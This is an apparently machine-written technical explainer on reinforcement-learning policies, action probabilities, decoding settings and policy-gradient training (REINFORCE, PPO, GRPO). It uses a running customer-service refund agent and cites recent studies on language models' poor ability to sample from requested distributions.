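# Policies, action probabilities and preference models in reinforcement learning and language-model agents

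## States, actions, policies and preference models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to act from the consequences of its actions. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. After each action, the environment returns new information and sometimes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and the agent learns by changing this rule to get more reward. Researchers developed the framework on games, robots and control problems and later applied it to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. A language model that can use software tools to search a database, send a message or move money has a policy in the same sense.

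Many tasks have no obvious reward. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, for example, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A preference model learns from such comparisons to predict which of two behaviours a judge would favour. Developers use these predictions to train policies and to select among the actions a policy proposes. Policies and preference models are easy to confuse because both produce probabilities, but a policy gives the probability that an agent will take an action, while a preference model gives the probability that a judge will prefer one behaviour to another.

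### A refund request

For example, a customer asks an online shop's customer-service agent for a refund. The agent can look up the order, issue the refund, refuse, or escalate the case to a person. The policy network gives these actions logits, or unnormalised scores, of 2, 1, 0 and -1 respectively. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Out of a hundred identical requests, the agent would therefore look up the order in about 64.

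The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a rule for rewards. The state, s, is what the policy conditions on, and the action, a, is what the agent does next. π(a|s) is the probability that policy π gives to action a in state s, so π(look up | refund request) = 0.64 means that the policy gives "look up" a probability of 0.64 when the state is a refund request.

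"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier events have no further effect on what comes next. The state therefore has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If the customer gave the order number two messages earlier, the latest message alone would not be enough to serve as the state.

One run through the process produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, writes its probability as a product. Leaving out the factor for random rewards, the product is

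p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Suppose the agent looks up the order (0.64), the database shows a purchase that qualifies for a refund (say 0.7), and the agent then issues the refund (say 0.9). Given the request, the probability of this path is 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.40. The first and last factors come from the agent's policy, and the middle one comes from the environment. Training can change only the policy's factors, but doing so also changes which situations the agent encounters.

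### Reward, return, value and advantage

A reward belongs to a single step. What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. A customer-service agent trained that way would have no incentive to look anything up, because a lookup brings no immediate reward and helps only by improving a later decision. For tasks with a known, finite length, γ can be 1.

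Returns vary from run to run, so the theory works with averages. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return when the agent takes action a first and follows its policy afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the shop gives a reward of 1 when a case ends correctly and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. An action's value is then the probability that the case ends correctly after that action. The action values below are illustrative assumptions, and the other columns are calculated from them and the logits.

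| Action | Logit | Probability | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.14 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.56 |
| Escalate to a person | −1 | 0.03 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

The value of the state is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.66. The advantages, weighted the same way, average to zero, as they do for any policy. Escalating has a higher action value than paying at once, yet this policy does it far less often, a kind of mismatch that training is supposed to correct. An advantage also depends on the policy it is measured against. If the policy always refused in this state and otherwise behaved the same, V would be 0.10 and escalating would have an advantage of +0.50.

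### What the agent cannot observe

A plain MDP assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world. A customer-service agent receives only a message, which does not show whether the parcel arrived, whether the customer is honest or whether the payment has already been refunded. Two customers can write the same sentence in situations that call for different actions. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models such cases with a hidden world state and an agent that receives only observations that depend on it.

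In this setting, a policy can do better by conditioning on the history, meaning the past observations and actions plus the current observation, than by responding only to the latest observation. In principle, the agent could compress that history into a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. Murphy calls the exact calculation "wildly intractable" and describes approximations that need less computation, such as keeping only the last few observations or using a recurrent neural network to maintain a summary of the history. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), planning under partial observation still requires an algorithm to maintain memory and possibly to reason about beliefs over the hidden states.

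Partial observation also makes the lookup useful, since the lookup only gives the agent information and does not change the customer's situation. Murphy cautions that recurrent policies often work well but typically do not plan such information-gathering actions, because they do not explicitly represent their uncertainty. Training across many related tasks can still produce this behaviour.

### A language model as a policy

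A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one, appends it and repeats. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes this process as a token-level POMDP. The observation is the sequence of tokens so far, and the action is the next token. One action is a special token that ends the sequence. The reward arrives only then, as one number for the complete text. The paper also calls the complete text an "action".

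Both usages are common, and they are consistent with each other. The probability of a whole turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the command that issues a refund took three tokens, with probabilities 0.30, 0.88 and 0.90, the whole command would have a probability of about 0.24, the figure in the table. Usually a model can write the same command in several ways, perhaps with a sentence of explanation in front, and the probability of the action is then the sum of the probabilities of all these versions. The policy with four actions is therefore a coarser description of the same system, and it is more useful for most questions about an agent's conduct.

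A language-model agent puts this generator inside a loop. The context, which is the text the model receives as input, starts with the shop's instructions and the customer's message. The model writes a turn, which may contain a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, such as a database query with an order number. If there is one, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model writes its next turn from the longer text. The loop ends when the model writes a final reply or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps. In the terms above, the state is the text of the interaction so far, and the action is one token, one complete turn or one tool call, depending on the level of description.

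When a model is only writing, the effect of an action is trivial to predict because the new token joins the text and nothing else happens. Murphy lists what changes when an agent acts on an outside environment, as it does when using tools: the agent typically does not know the effect of an action in advance, the effect may be random, the reward may come much later, and some actions cannot be undone. Recovering money that has left the shop's account, for example, is harder than redrafting an unsent apology.

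The context also grows with every turn. Some systems keep the input manageable by cutting off older parts or having a language model summarise them, but this brings back the problem of partial observation. If the result of the lookup is lost from the context, the agent has to decide about an order it no longer has information on.

### Preference models and reward models

In the table, the reward came from a rule that a program could check. Often no such rule exists, and developers instead train a reward model, a network that reads a behaviour and returns a single score. Most preference models combine a reward model with a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one behaviour to the other. The formula is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that this probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A judge might compare a transcript in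 which the agent checks the order and pays with one in which it refuses without checking. After training on many such comparisons, the reward model should give higher scores to transcripts in which the agent checks, including ones that no judge has read. Developers can then train the agent on this score instead of the environment's reward in an MDP. The score only estimates what judges would say, and judges can be wrong about whether a case ended correctly.

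### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities describe the shape of a policy and how far it has moved. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are in a given state:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over all actions

With natural logarithms, the refund policy has an entropy of 0.95. Entropy would be 1.39, the maximum for four options, if all four actions were equally likely, and 0 if one action were certain. It does not measure how good a policy is, since an agent that refuses every customer also has an entropy of 0. Entropy also depends on whether it is measured over texts or over actions. A model that words its apology in a hundred different ways but always escalates would have high entropy over texts and zero entropy over the four actions.

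KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler, the statisticians who introduced it) measures how far one distribution, π, has moved from another, π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The reference policy, π_ref, is normally the model as it was at the start of training. Murphy describes the common practice of subtracting a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy from drifting too far from π_ref. If the reference policy gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25, the refund policy's divergence from it is 0.44. In the other direction the divergence is 0.55, so the order of the two policies matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If π gives some probability to an action that has zero probability under π_ref, the divergence is infinite.

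Summing over every text a language model might write is impossible, so training systems estimate the divergence from samples. They draw an action from π, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and average over many draws. In the example, that logarithm is +0.95 for a lookup, −0.05 for a refund, −1.05 for a refusal and −2.05 for an escalation. The average is 0.44, but the values from single draws vary widely and can be negative, so practitioners often use estimators with less variance.

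### Three meanings of "preference"

The word "preference" has at least three uses in this literature, and they refer to different things.

Textbooks on reinforcement learning use the word "preference" for the scores inside a policy. In *CMPUT 365 Introduction to RL*, slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado gives each action a numerical preference. A larger preference makes the action more likely, but it has no meaning in terms of reward. Only the differences between preferences affect the probabilities, so in his worked tables preferences of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same probabilities (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09) as preferences of 4, 3 and 2. The four logits in the refund example are also action preferences, so adding 100 to each of them would not change the agent's behaviour.

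In work on preference models, a "preference" is a choice between two behaviours made by a rater, who may be a person or another AI system. These choices are separate from the policy. A rater who dislikes waiting may favour an immediate refund over a lookup, but the agent's logits stay at 2 and 1 until someone trains the agent on that choice.

People also say that an agent "prefers" whatever it tends to choose. This use of the word summarises observed behaviour, which depends on how the operator runs the system as well as on the scores. When the customer-service agent samples actions from its policy, it looks up the order in about 64 cases out of 100. If the operator has it always take the highest-scoring action, the same logits produce a lookup every time, and an observer who saw only the choices would infer a much stronger preference.

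## How a policy turns scores into action probabilities

The softmax function turns the refund agent's logits (2 for looking up the order, 1 for refunding, 0 for refusing and −1 for escalating) into probabilities. With z(a) for the logit of action a, it is

π(a|s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), summed over all actions b

Exponentiating the four logits gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing each number by this total gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

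Every logit affects every probability. If training raised the logit for escalation from −1 to 1, the probability of a lookup would fall from 0.64 to 0.53, even though its own logit stayed the same. The odds of a lookup over a refund would stay at 2.72 to 1, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Each point of difference multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

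Softmax gives every action a probability above zero. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods*, explain that designers usually want this during learning because it keeps the agent exploring. For example, an agent that never escalates a case cannot discover that escalating works.

### Temperature

An operator can make the policy more or less random without retraining it by dividing every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

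π(a|s) = exp(z(a)/T) / Σ exp(z(b)/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The table shows the effect of three temperatures on the same logits. The last column is calculated from the illustrative action values in the previous section (0.80, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60), assuming that the agent's behavior after this step stays the same.

| Temperature | Look up | Refund | Refuse | Escalate | Entropy | Average return |
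|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 1.25 | 0.58 |

As T approaches 0, the agent always takes the action with the highest logit. As T grows very large, all four probabilities approach 0.25.

A lower temperature raises the average return here only because the lookup has both the highest logit and the highest action value. If refusing had the highest logit instead, a lower temperature would have made the agent refuse more often. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the actions, so escalation stays the least likely action at every setting.

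### Choosing from action values

An agent can also choose directly from estimated action values, without a policy network. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. With ε = 0.1 and the action values above, it looks up the order with probability 0.925 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.025. It therefore refuses as often as it escalates, although refusing is much worse. *Policy Gradient Actor-Critic Methods*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, criticises the rule for exploring without favouring actions that are nearly as good as the best or whose values are especially uncertain.

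Under this rule, a small change in the estimates can also cause a large change in the action probabilities. If the estimates for looking up and escalating were 0.601 and 0.600, adding 0.002 to the second would raise the probability of escalating from 0.025 to 0.925. A softmax policy's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, which Sutton and Barto give as a main reason why methods that train such policies have stronger convergence guarantees.

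Applying the softmax directly to the action values would avoid the jump, but the agent would often choose worse actions. At a temperature of 1, action values of 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60 produce probabilities of 0.33, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.27, so the agent would look up the order in only a third of cases. More accurate estimates would not help, because the true values differ by only these amounts. A lower temperature would help, but choosing it well requires knowing roughly how far apart the values are, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Logits, unlike action values, have no true values to converge to, so training can keep raising the logit of the best action until the policy is as close to certain as the task requires.

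### Continuous actions

Some actions are quantities. Suppose the shop lets its agent offer a goodwill credit of any amount. The network cannot list a logit for every possible amount, so it outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and the agent draws the amount from it:

a = μ(s) + σ(s) × n, where n is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

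Under a Gaussian policy with a mean of 10 dollars and a standard deviation of 2 dollars, an agent that draws 0.5 from a standard normal distribution offers 11 dollars. Over many cases, about 68 percent of its offers fall between 8 and 12 dollars. The standard deviation acts much like temperature, since a larger one makes the agent try amounts further from the mean. In the version Sutton and Barto describe, the mean is a linear function of the state's features, and the standard deviation is the exponential of another linear function, which keeps it positive. When an action has several components, such as the torques of four motors, the mean and standard deviation are vectors.

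For a Gaussian policy, π(a|s) is a probability density, and the probability that an offer falls within some range is the area under the density curve over that range. A density can be greater than 1. If the standard deviation were 0.2 dollars, the density at the mean would be about 2.

### When a random policy is best

If an agent observes the full state of an MDP, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. In the refund example, always looking up the order has an average return of 0.80, against 0.66 for the mixture. Randomness can still help the agent while it is learning which action is best.

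This changes when the policy cannot tell different states apart. Sutton and Barto give the example of a corridor of three squares with a goal beyond the right-hand end. The agent starts in the leftmost square, can go left or right, and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. In the middle square the actions are reversed, so "right" moves the agent left. All three squares look the same to the agent, so its policy must choose "right" with the same probability, p, in each of them.

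An agent that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two squares forever. One that always chooses "left" never leaves the first. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has only two options, p = 0.95 and p = 0.05, with values below −44 and −82 respectively. A softmax policy can learn any probability, and the best is about 0.59, with a value of about −11.6. Solving the equations for the three squares gives the value of the start as

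V = −2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

By this formula, a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 would score −12, so nearly all of the gain comes from mixing the two actions rather than from finding the exact probability.

The random policy is the best one only for an agent without memory. An agent that counted its steps could choose "right", "left", "right" and reach the goal in three steps. A language-model agent usually has its earlier actions in its context, so it may not need randomness if it uses that history better.

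Memory doesn't remove the need to randomize against an opponent who adapts. A poker player who bluffs predictably loses money, and the best strategy mixes actions with specific probabilities. Similarly, if a shop's agent checks every claim above 50 dollars and pays the rest immediately, dishonest customers will claim 49. If the agent also checks a random fraction of the small claims, no amount is certain to pass.

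### From tokens to actions

A language model applies the softmax to token scores, and the probability of a complete turn is the product of its token probabilities. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the complete turn, including the decision to end it, as the action, because the environment doesn't respond until the turn is finished. Methods that train on whole turns use the product of token probabilities to compare a turn's probability under the old and new policies.

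The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a text gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.98, the product is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, for twenty tokens and less than 0.02 for two hundred. A model can therefore assign a high probability to every token and still be unlikely to write the same page twice. Software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the product for a long text is too small for a computer to store accurately.

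An action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, so an action can be likely even if each of those strings is unlikely. Suppose the lookup has returned and the agent now either refunds or refuses. The model has three wordings for the refund, each with a probability of 0.22, and one wording for the refusal, with a probability of 0.34. The refund is the more likely action, with a probability of 3 × 0.22 = 0.66, even though the refusal is the most likely single string.

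For the same reason, an observer cannot simply read the action probabilities off the first token. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the logits for that token do not separate the two actions. Similarly, if a model's vocabulary splits "refund" and "refuse" after "ref", the shop's agent's decision only appears at the second token.

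### Hidden reasoning

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, and the environment never receives it. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model puts its reasoning in one marked block and its action in another, and the environment extracts only the action. In the paper's tests on puzzle games and a simulated online shop, reasoning made up 85 to 97 percent of the tokens that small Qwen2.5 models generated before any reinforcement learning.

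Multiplying all the token probabilities in such a response gives the probability of one particular piece of reasoning together with the action. The probability of the action alone is a sum over every piece of reasoning, r, that could have come before it:

π(a|s) = Σ π(r|s) × π(a|s, r), summed over all r

Suppose that in 70 percent of cases the model's reasoning concludes that the order needs checking, and the model then looks it up with probability 0.90. In the other 30 percent, the reasoning concludes that the customer has supplied enough information, and the probability of a lookup is 0.04. The overall probability of a lookup is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.64. Measured after the reasoning, at the moment of action, the probability is either 0.90 or 0.04, depending on the run, and never 0.64. Gu and colleagues avoided measuring probabilities after the reasoning in their main experiments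 because the reasoning may already have settled on an answer, and the logits would then only reflect that answer.

The sum has too many terms to compute, but an evaluator can estimate it by running the agent many times from the same state and counting how often each action results. Each run samples its reasoning with the probability the policy assigns to it, so the observed frequencies approach the action probabilities as the number of runs grows. For N independent runs, the standard error of an action's frequency is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the action's true probability. If p is 0.64, the standard error is about 0.05 with 100 runs and 0.015 with 1,000.

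If the action is short and can be worded in only a few ways, the evaluator can get a somewhat more precise estimate by recording the action's probability after each piece of reasoning and averaging the results. In the example, this reduces the variance by about a third. The remaining variance comes from the reasoning, and only more runs reduce it.

Rare actions are harder to measure. If an action has a probability of 0.002, about 82 percent of 100-run samples will not include it. If an action never occurs in N runs, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below roughly 3/N. An agent that makes no improper refunds in 100 runs could therefore still make them at a rate of nearly 3 percent.

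### Decoding settings as part of the policy

Decoding settings control how software selects output tokens from the logits, including which tokens it can select. Changing these settings changes the policy even when the network stays the same. Temperature is one such setting. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, removes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Greedy decoding always selects the most likely token.

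The table shows what some settings do to the refund agent if each action is a single token.

| Setting | Look up | Refund | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p 0.95 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row uses the temperature and top-p that Gu and colleagues list as recommended for Qwen3, a family of open models. Together they remove two of the four actions, though neither value looks extreme. Top-p alone would remove escalation, because the first three actions already have a combined probability of 0.968. If the shop relied on the agent to hand a few percent of cases to a person, these settings would stop it from ever doing so in this state.

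The effects are harder to predict when an action has several wordings. In the earlier example, three refund wordings each have probability 0.22 and the refusal has 0.34. Suppose each of the four begins with a different token, and that the first token determines the rest. Greedy decoding then picks the refusal's first token and refuses every time, although sampling at temperature 1 would refund 66 percent of the time. If the refund wordings all began with the same token, that token would have probability 0.66 and greedy decoding would refund every time. The same preferences over actions can therefore lead to opposite behaviour, depending on where the wordings diverge.

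Lower temperatures have a milder version of this effect. When the wordings differ from the first token onward, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the refund's probability from 0.66 to 0.56, and below about 0.4 the refusal becomes more likely than the refund. Operators often lower the temperature to make an agent do what it usually does more consistently, but here that would make the agent refuse more often.

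Constrained tool-call formats are a third way to change the policy. Many systems require the model's output to match a template, such as a function name followed by an order number. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the template and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the template requires a tool call and the agent can only refuse in plain text, the agent cannot refuse. In the running example, the probabilities of looking up, refunding and escalating would rise to 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A template that leaves no room for reasoning before the call changes the policy further, because the model then acts without the reasoning its choice would have depended on.

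Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can also produce different action probabilities from discarding invalid outputs afterwards. Suppose a model starts a refund call or an escalation call with probability 0.5 each. Without the constraint, it validly completes only 20 percent of the refund calls, because it usually breaks off to ask for the order number, and 90 percent of the escalation calls. Discarding the invalid outputs leaves refunds and escalations in the ratio 0.10 to 0.45, so about 18 percent of the valid calls are refunds. Blocking tokens forces the model to complete every call it starts, so half of the calls are refunds, including many where it would otherwise have asked for the order number.

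The probability of a language-model agent's action depends on the temperature, truncation and output format, so anyone who reports the probability needs to report these too. Even with the same settings and weights, two inference engines can compute slightly different logits.

### Sampling from a requested distribution

Every policy has action probabilities, but a language model may not be able to set them to the values someone asks for. This matters in practice when the best policy is random, as with spot checks for fraud. A classical agent leaves the random draw to an outside program, which uses the exact probabilities in the policy. A language model's outside sampler draws only tokens, so the model has to arrange its token probabilities to make the actions come out at the right rates.

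Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that models are bad at choosing answers with requested probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (2025) started with the simplest case, a choice between two answers. On the first decision, models switched from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other as the requested probability changed, roughly like a step function. If an agent behaved this way and was told to check 30 percent of small claims, it would check almost none or almost all of them.

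To test what an opponent could gain, Gu and colleagues told models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request. The prompt gave them the right strategy, which was to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit them. An attacker who learns how often the agent inspects each server attacks the one it inspects least. This succeeds 75 percent of the time against a uniform policy. Over 1,024 independent calls per model, it succeeded 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 percent of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one of the same two servers in nearly every call.

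Changing the decoding settings did not fix this kind of failure. In separate tests with Qwen3 models, the researchers varied top-p, top-k and temperature from 0 to 2. The samples failed statistical tests at every setting, although higher temperatures in this range brought the distributions somewhat closer to the target. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the samples still failed, and the models often didn't give their answer in the required format. Qwen3 did worse without reasoning, answering 42 every time when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. The order of the options also affected the choices. Given a list of five game moves that began with "left" and "right", a model favoured "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, it favoured "left" and "right".

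Training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to be part of the cause. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, for a random digit and read the probabilities of the first output token, with no reasoning beforehand. The base version, which had only the initial training, gave each digit a probability between 6 and 14 percent, while the reasoning version gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. The comparison covers only a few small open models on one task, so it does not identify which part of the later training is responsible.

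A broader benchmark, *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Each of its 448 tasks asks for one random outcome, such as a draw from a named distribution, the output of a random program or a shuffled list. The researchers queried each model 100 times per task, at temperature 1 and with reasoning off. They compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the true distribution using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model passed a task unless the p-value was below 0.0001.

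That standard is lenient, because with these sample sizes a model fails only if the gap exceeds roughly 0.22. To fail on a fair coin, it would have to answer "heads" more than about 72 times in 100, or fewer than 28. Even so, every model passed fewer than 40 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, while the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed 18 percent. Being more capable in general evidently does not give a model this skill. Reasoning raised scores somewhat but did not solve the problem.

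Results also depend on whether the model can see its earlier answers. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), which covers 11 models and 15 distributions, separates samples that a model writes in one response from samples that it produces in independent calls. In a single response, a model can balance its answers by choosing whatever has come up least. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a reasonably even spread of digits when shown all its previous samples. However, it tended to avoid recent digits, and an opponent could exploit that pattern. A customer-service agent that handles each customer in a separate conversation cannot balance its choices this way, because it has no record of the earlier ones.

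Language models have more trouble producing randomness than using it. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random seed, strong models could convert it into a draw from the requested distribution, although they made errors when the conversion was complicated. A shop that wants to check one small claim in twenty can therefore have an ordinary program draw a random number from 1 to 20 for each claim and put it in the agent's context. The number is then part of the state, and the agent can follow a fixed rule of checking the claim if the number is 1 and paying it otherwise.

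## How reinforcement learning changes the probabilities

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in small steps so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. They use the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities to find the direction of each step, because they cannot differentiate the reward, which comes from databases, customers and other things outside the network.

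### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, R(τ) for the return of a trajectory and J(θ) for the average return:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ), summed over all trajectories τ

Changing θ changes how likely each trajectory is, but not the return it brings. The gradient of J is therefore Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ). Nobody can compute this sum over every possible trajectory, and sampling cannot estimate it in this form, because its terms are not weighted by probabilities. The log-probability identity solves the problem. The derivative of log p is ∇p/p, so

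∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ)

Substituting this into the sum turns it into an average, which sampling can estimate:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the environment, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ and drop out:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)], summed over the steps t

A training system can therefore run the agent, record its actions and returns, and compute the gradient without knowing how the environment works. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. Since an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, most versions replace R(τ) with the return from that action onwards. This removes some of the noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average.

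### One update

For a softmax policy, the gradient of log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) with respect to the logit of the action taken, a, and −π(b|s) with respect to the logit of every other action b. Suppose the refund agent samples "escalate", the case ends correctly, and the training system gives the escalation an advantage of +1 and takes a step of size 1.

| Action | Old logit | Change | New logit | Old probability | New probability |
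|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 | −0.64 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Issue the refund | 1 | −0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Refuse | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Escalate to a person | −1 | +0.97 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The probabilities of refunding and refusing also rise, although the agent learned nothing about either. The update lowers each untried action's logit in proportion to its probability. The lookup is the most probable untried action, so its logit falls the most, and some of the probability it loses goes to refunding and refusing. A real network also shares its weights between states, so an update after one refund request changes the probabilities in many other situations.

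An update from a single sample can make the policy worse. The update above did so slightly, because escalation's true advantage under this policy is −0.06. Over many samples, the average change in an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage, which is +0.089 for looking up, −0.038 for refunding, −0.049 for refusing and −0.002 for escalating. The logit for escalation barely changes because the agent rarely escalates. Even if escalation had an advantage of +0.50, its logit would rise by only 0.016 per step on average.

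### Baselines and critics

The +1 in the example is the return itself. Most systems subtract a baseline, b, from the return first. This does not change the average gradient as long as b does not depend on the action:

E[b ∇log π(a|s)] = b Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = b Σ ∇π(a|s) = b ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are. In the refund example, the baseline's effect on the escalation logit is proportional to 0.968 in the 3.2 percent of cases where the agent escalates and to −0.032 in the other 96.8 percent, so its average effect is zero.

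The usual baseline is the value of the state, V(s), which makes the return minus the baseline an estimate of the advantage. With a baseline of 0.66, a successful escalation has an estimated advantage of +0.34, and its probability rises to 0.05, compared with 0.12 without a baseline. A failed escalation, which would have changed nothing without a baseline, now has an estimated advantage of −0.66, and its probability falls to 0.01. The baseline doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but it reduces their variance, by more than half for the logit of the lookup.

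Many systems train a second network, called a critic, to estimate V(s). The critic also helps to divide credit between the steps of a trajectory. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) first computes how much the estimated value changed at each step and then adds a discounted share of the later changes:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Suppose the agent looks up the order and finds a purchase that qualifies, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.66 to 0.90. The agent then pays the refund, the case ends correctly and the reward is 1. With γ = 1, δ is +0.24 for the lookup and +0.10 for the refund. If λ is 0, the lookup's advantage is +0.24, which depends entirely on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. If λ is 1, the advantage is +0.34, the actual return minus the first estimate. Errors in the later estimate don't affect this value, but chance events after the lookup do. Intermediate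 values of λ balance these two sources of error.

### PPO and the clipped ratio

Running a language-model agent to collect trajectories is usually the slowest part of its training, so developers want to take several steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. The importance ratio corrects for the difference:

w = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

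After the update in the table, the ratio is 0.76 for a lookup and 3.8 for an escalation. If the old policy produced 64 lookups and 3 escalations in 100 runs, weighting by these ratios gives about 49 lookups and 12 escalations, as in a batch from the new policy. The correction is right on average but noisy, because each of the few escalations counts almost four times.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how far the ratio can move the policy. It maximises

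E[min(w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)]

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so the action's gradient becomes zero. An action at 0.032 can rise only to about 0.038 before this happens, while one at 0.644 can rise to about 0.77. With a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping applies only to movement in the direction the advantage favours. If a good action's ratio has dropped to 0.5, for example, its gradient still pushes it back up.

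PPO's clipping still allows a single step to change a probability by a large amount. The ratio is 1 before the first step on a batch, so clipping would not have prevented the step from 0.03 to 0.12. It would only have stopped later steps on the same batch from raising the probability of escalation further. Real training therefore combines clipping with small steps, and often with a KL penalty.

Because the limit is a ratio, the probability of an unlikely action can rise much less in absolute terms than that of a likely one. Escalation, at 0.032, can gain at most 0.006 in one batch, while the action at 0.644 can gain 0.129. Even if the clip binds every time, escalation takes 16 batches to rise from 0.032 to 0.5, however good an action it is.

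### GRPO and DAPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a 2024 method from researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, removes the critic. For each task, the agent runs several times from the same starting point, and the method compares each run's reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

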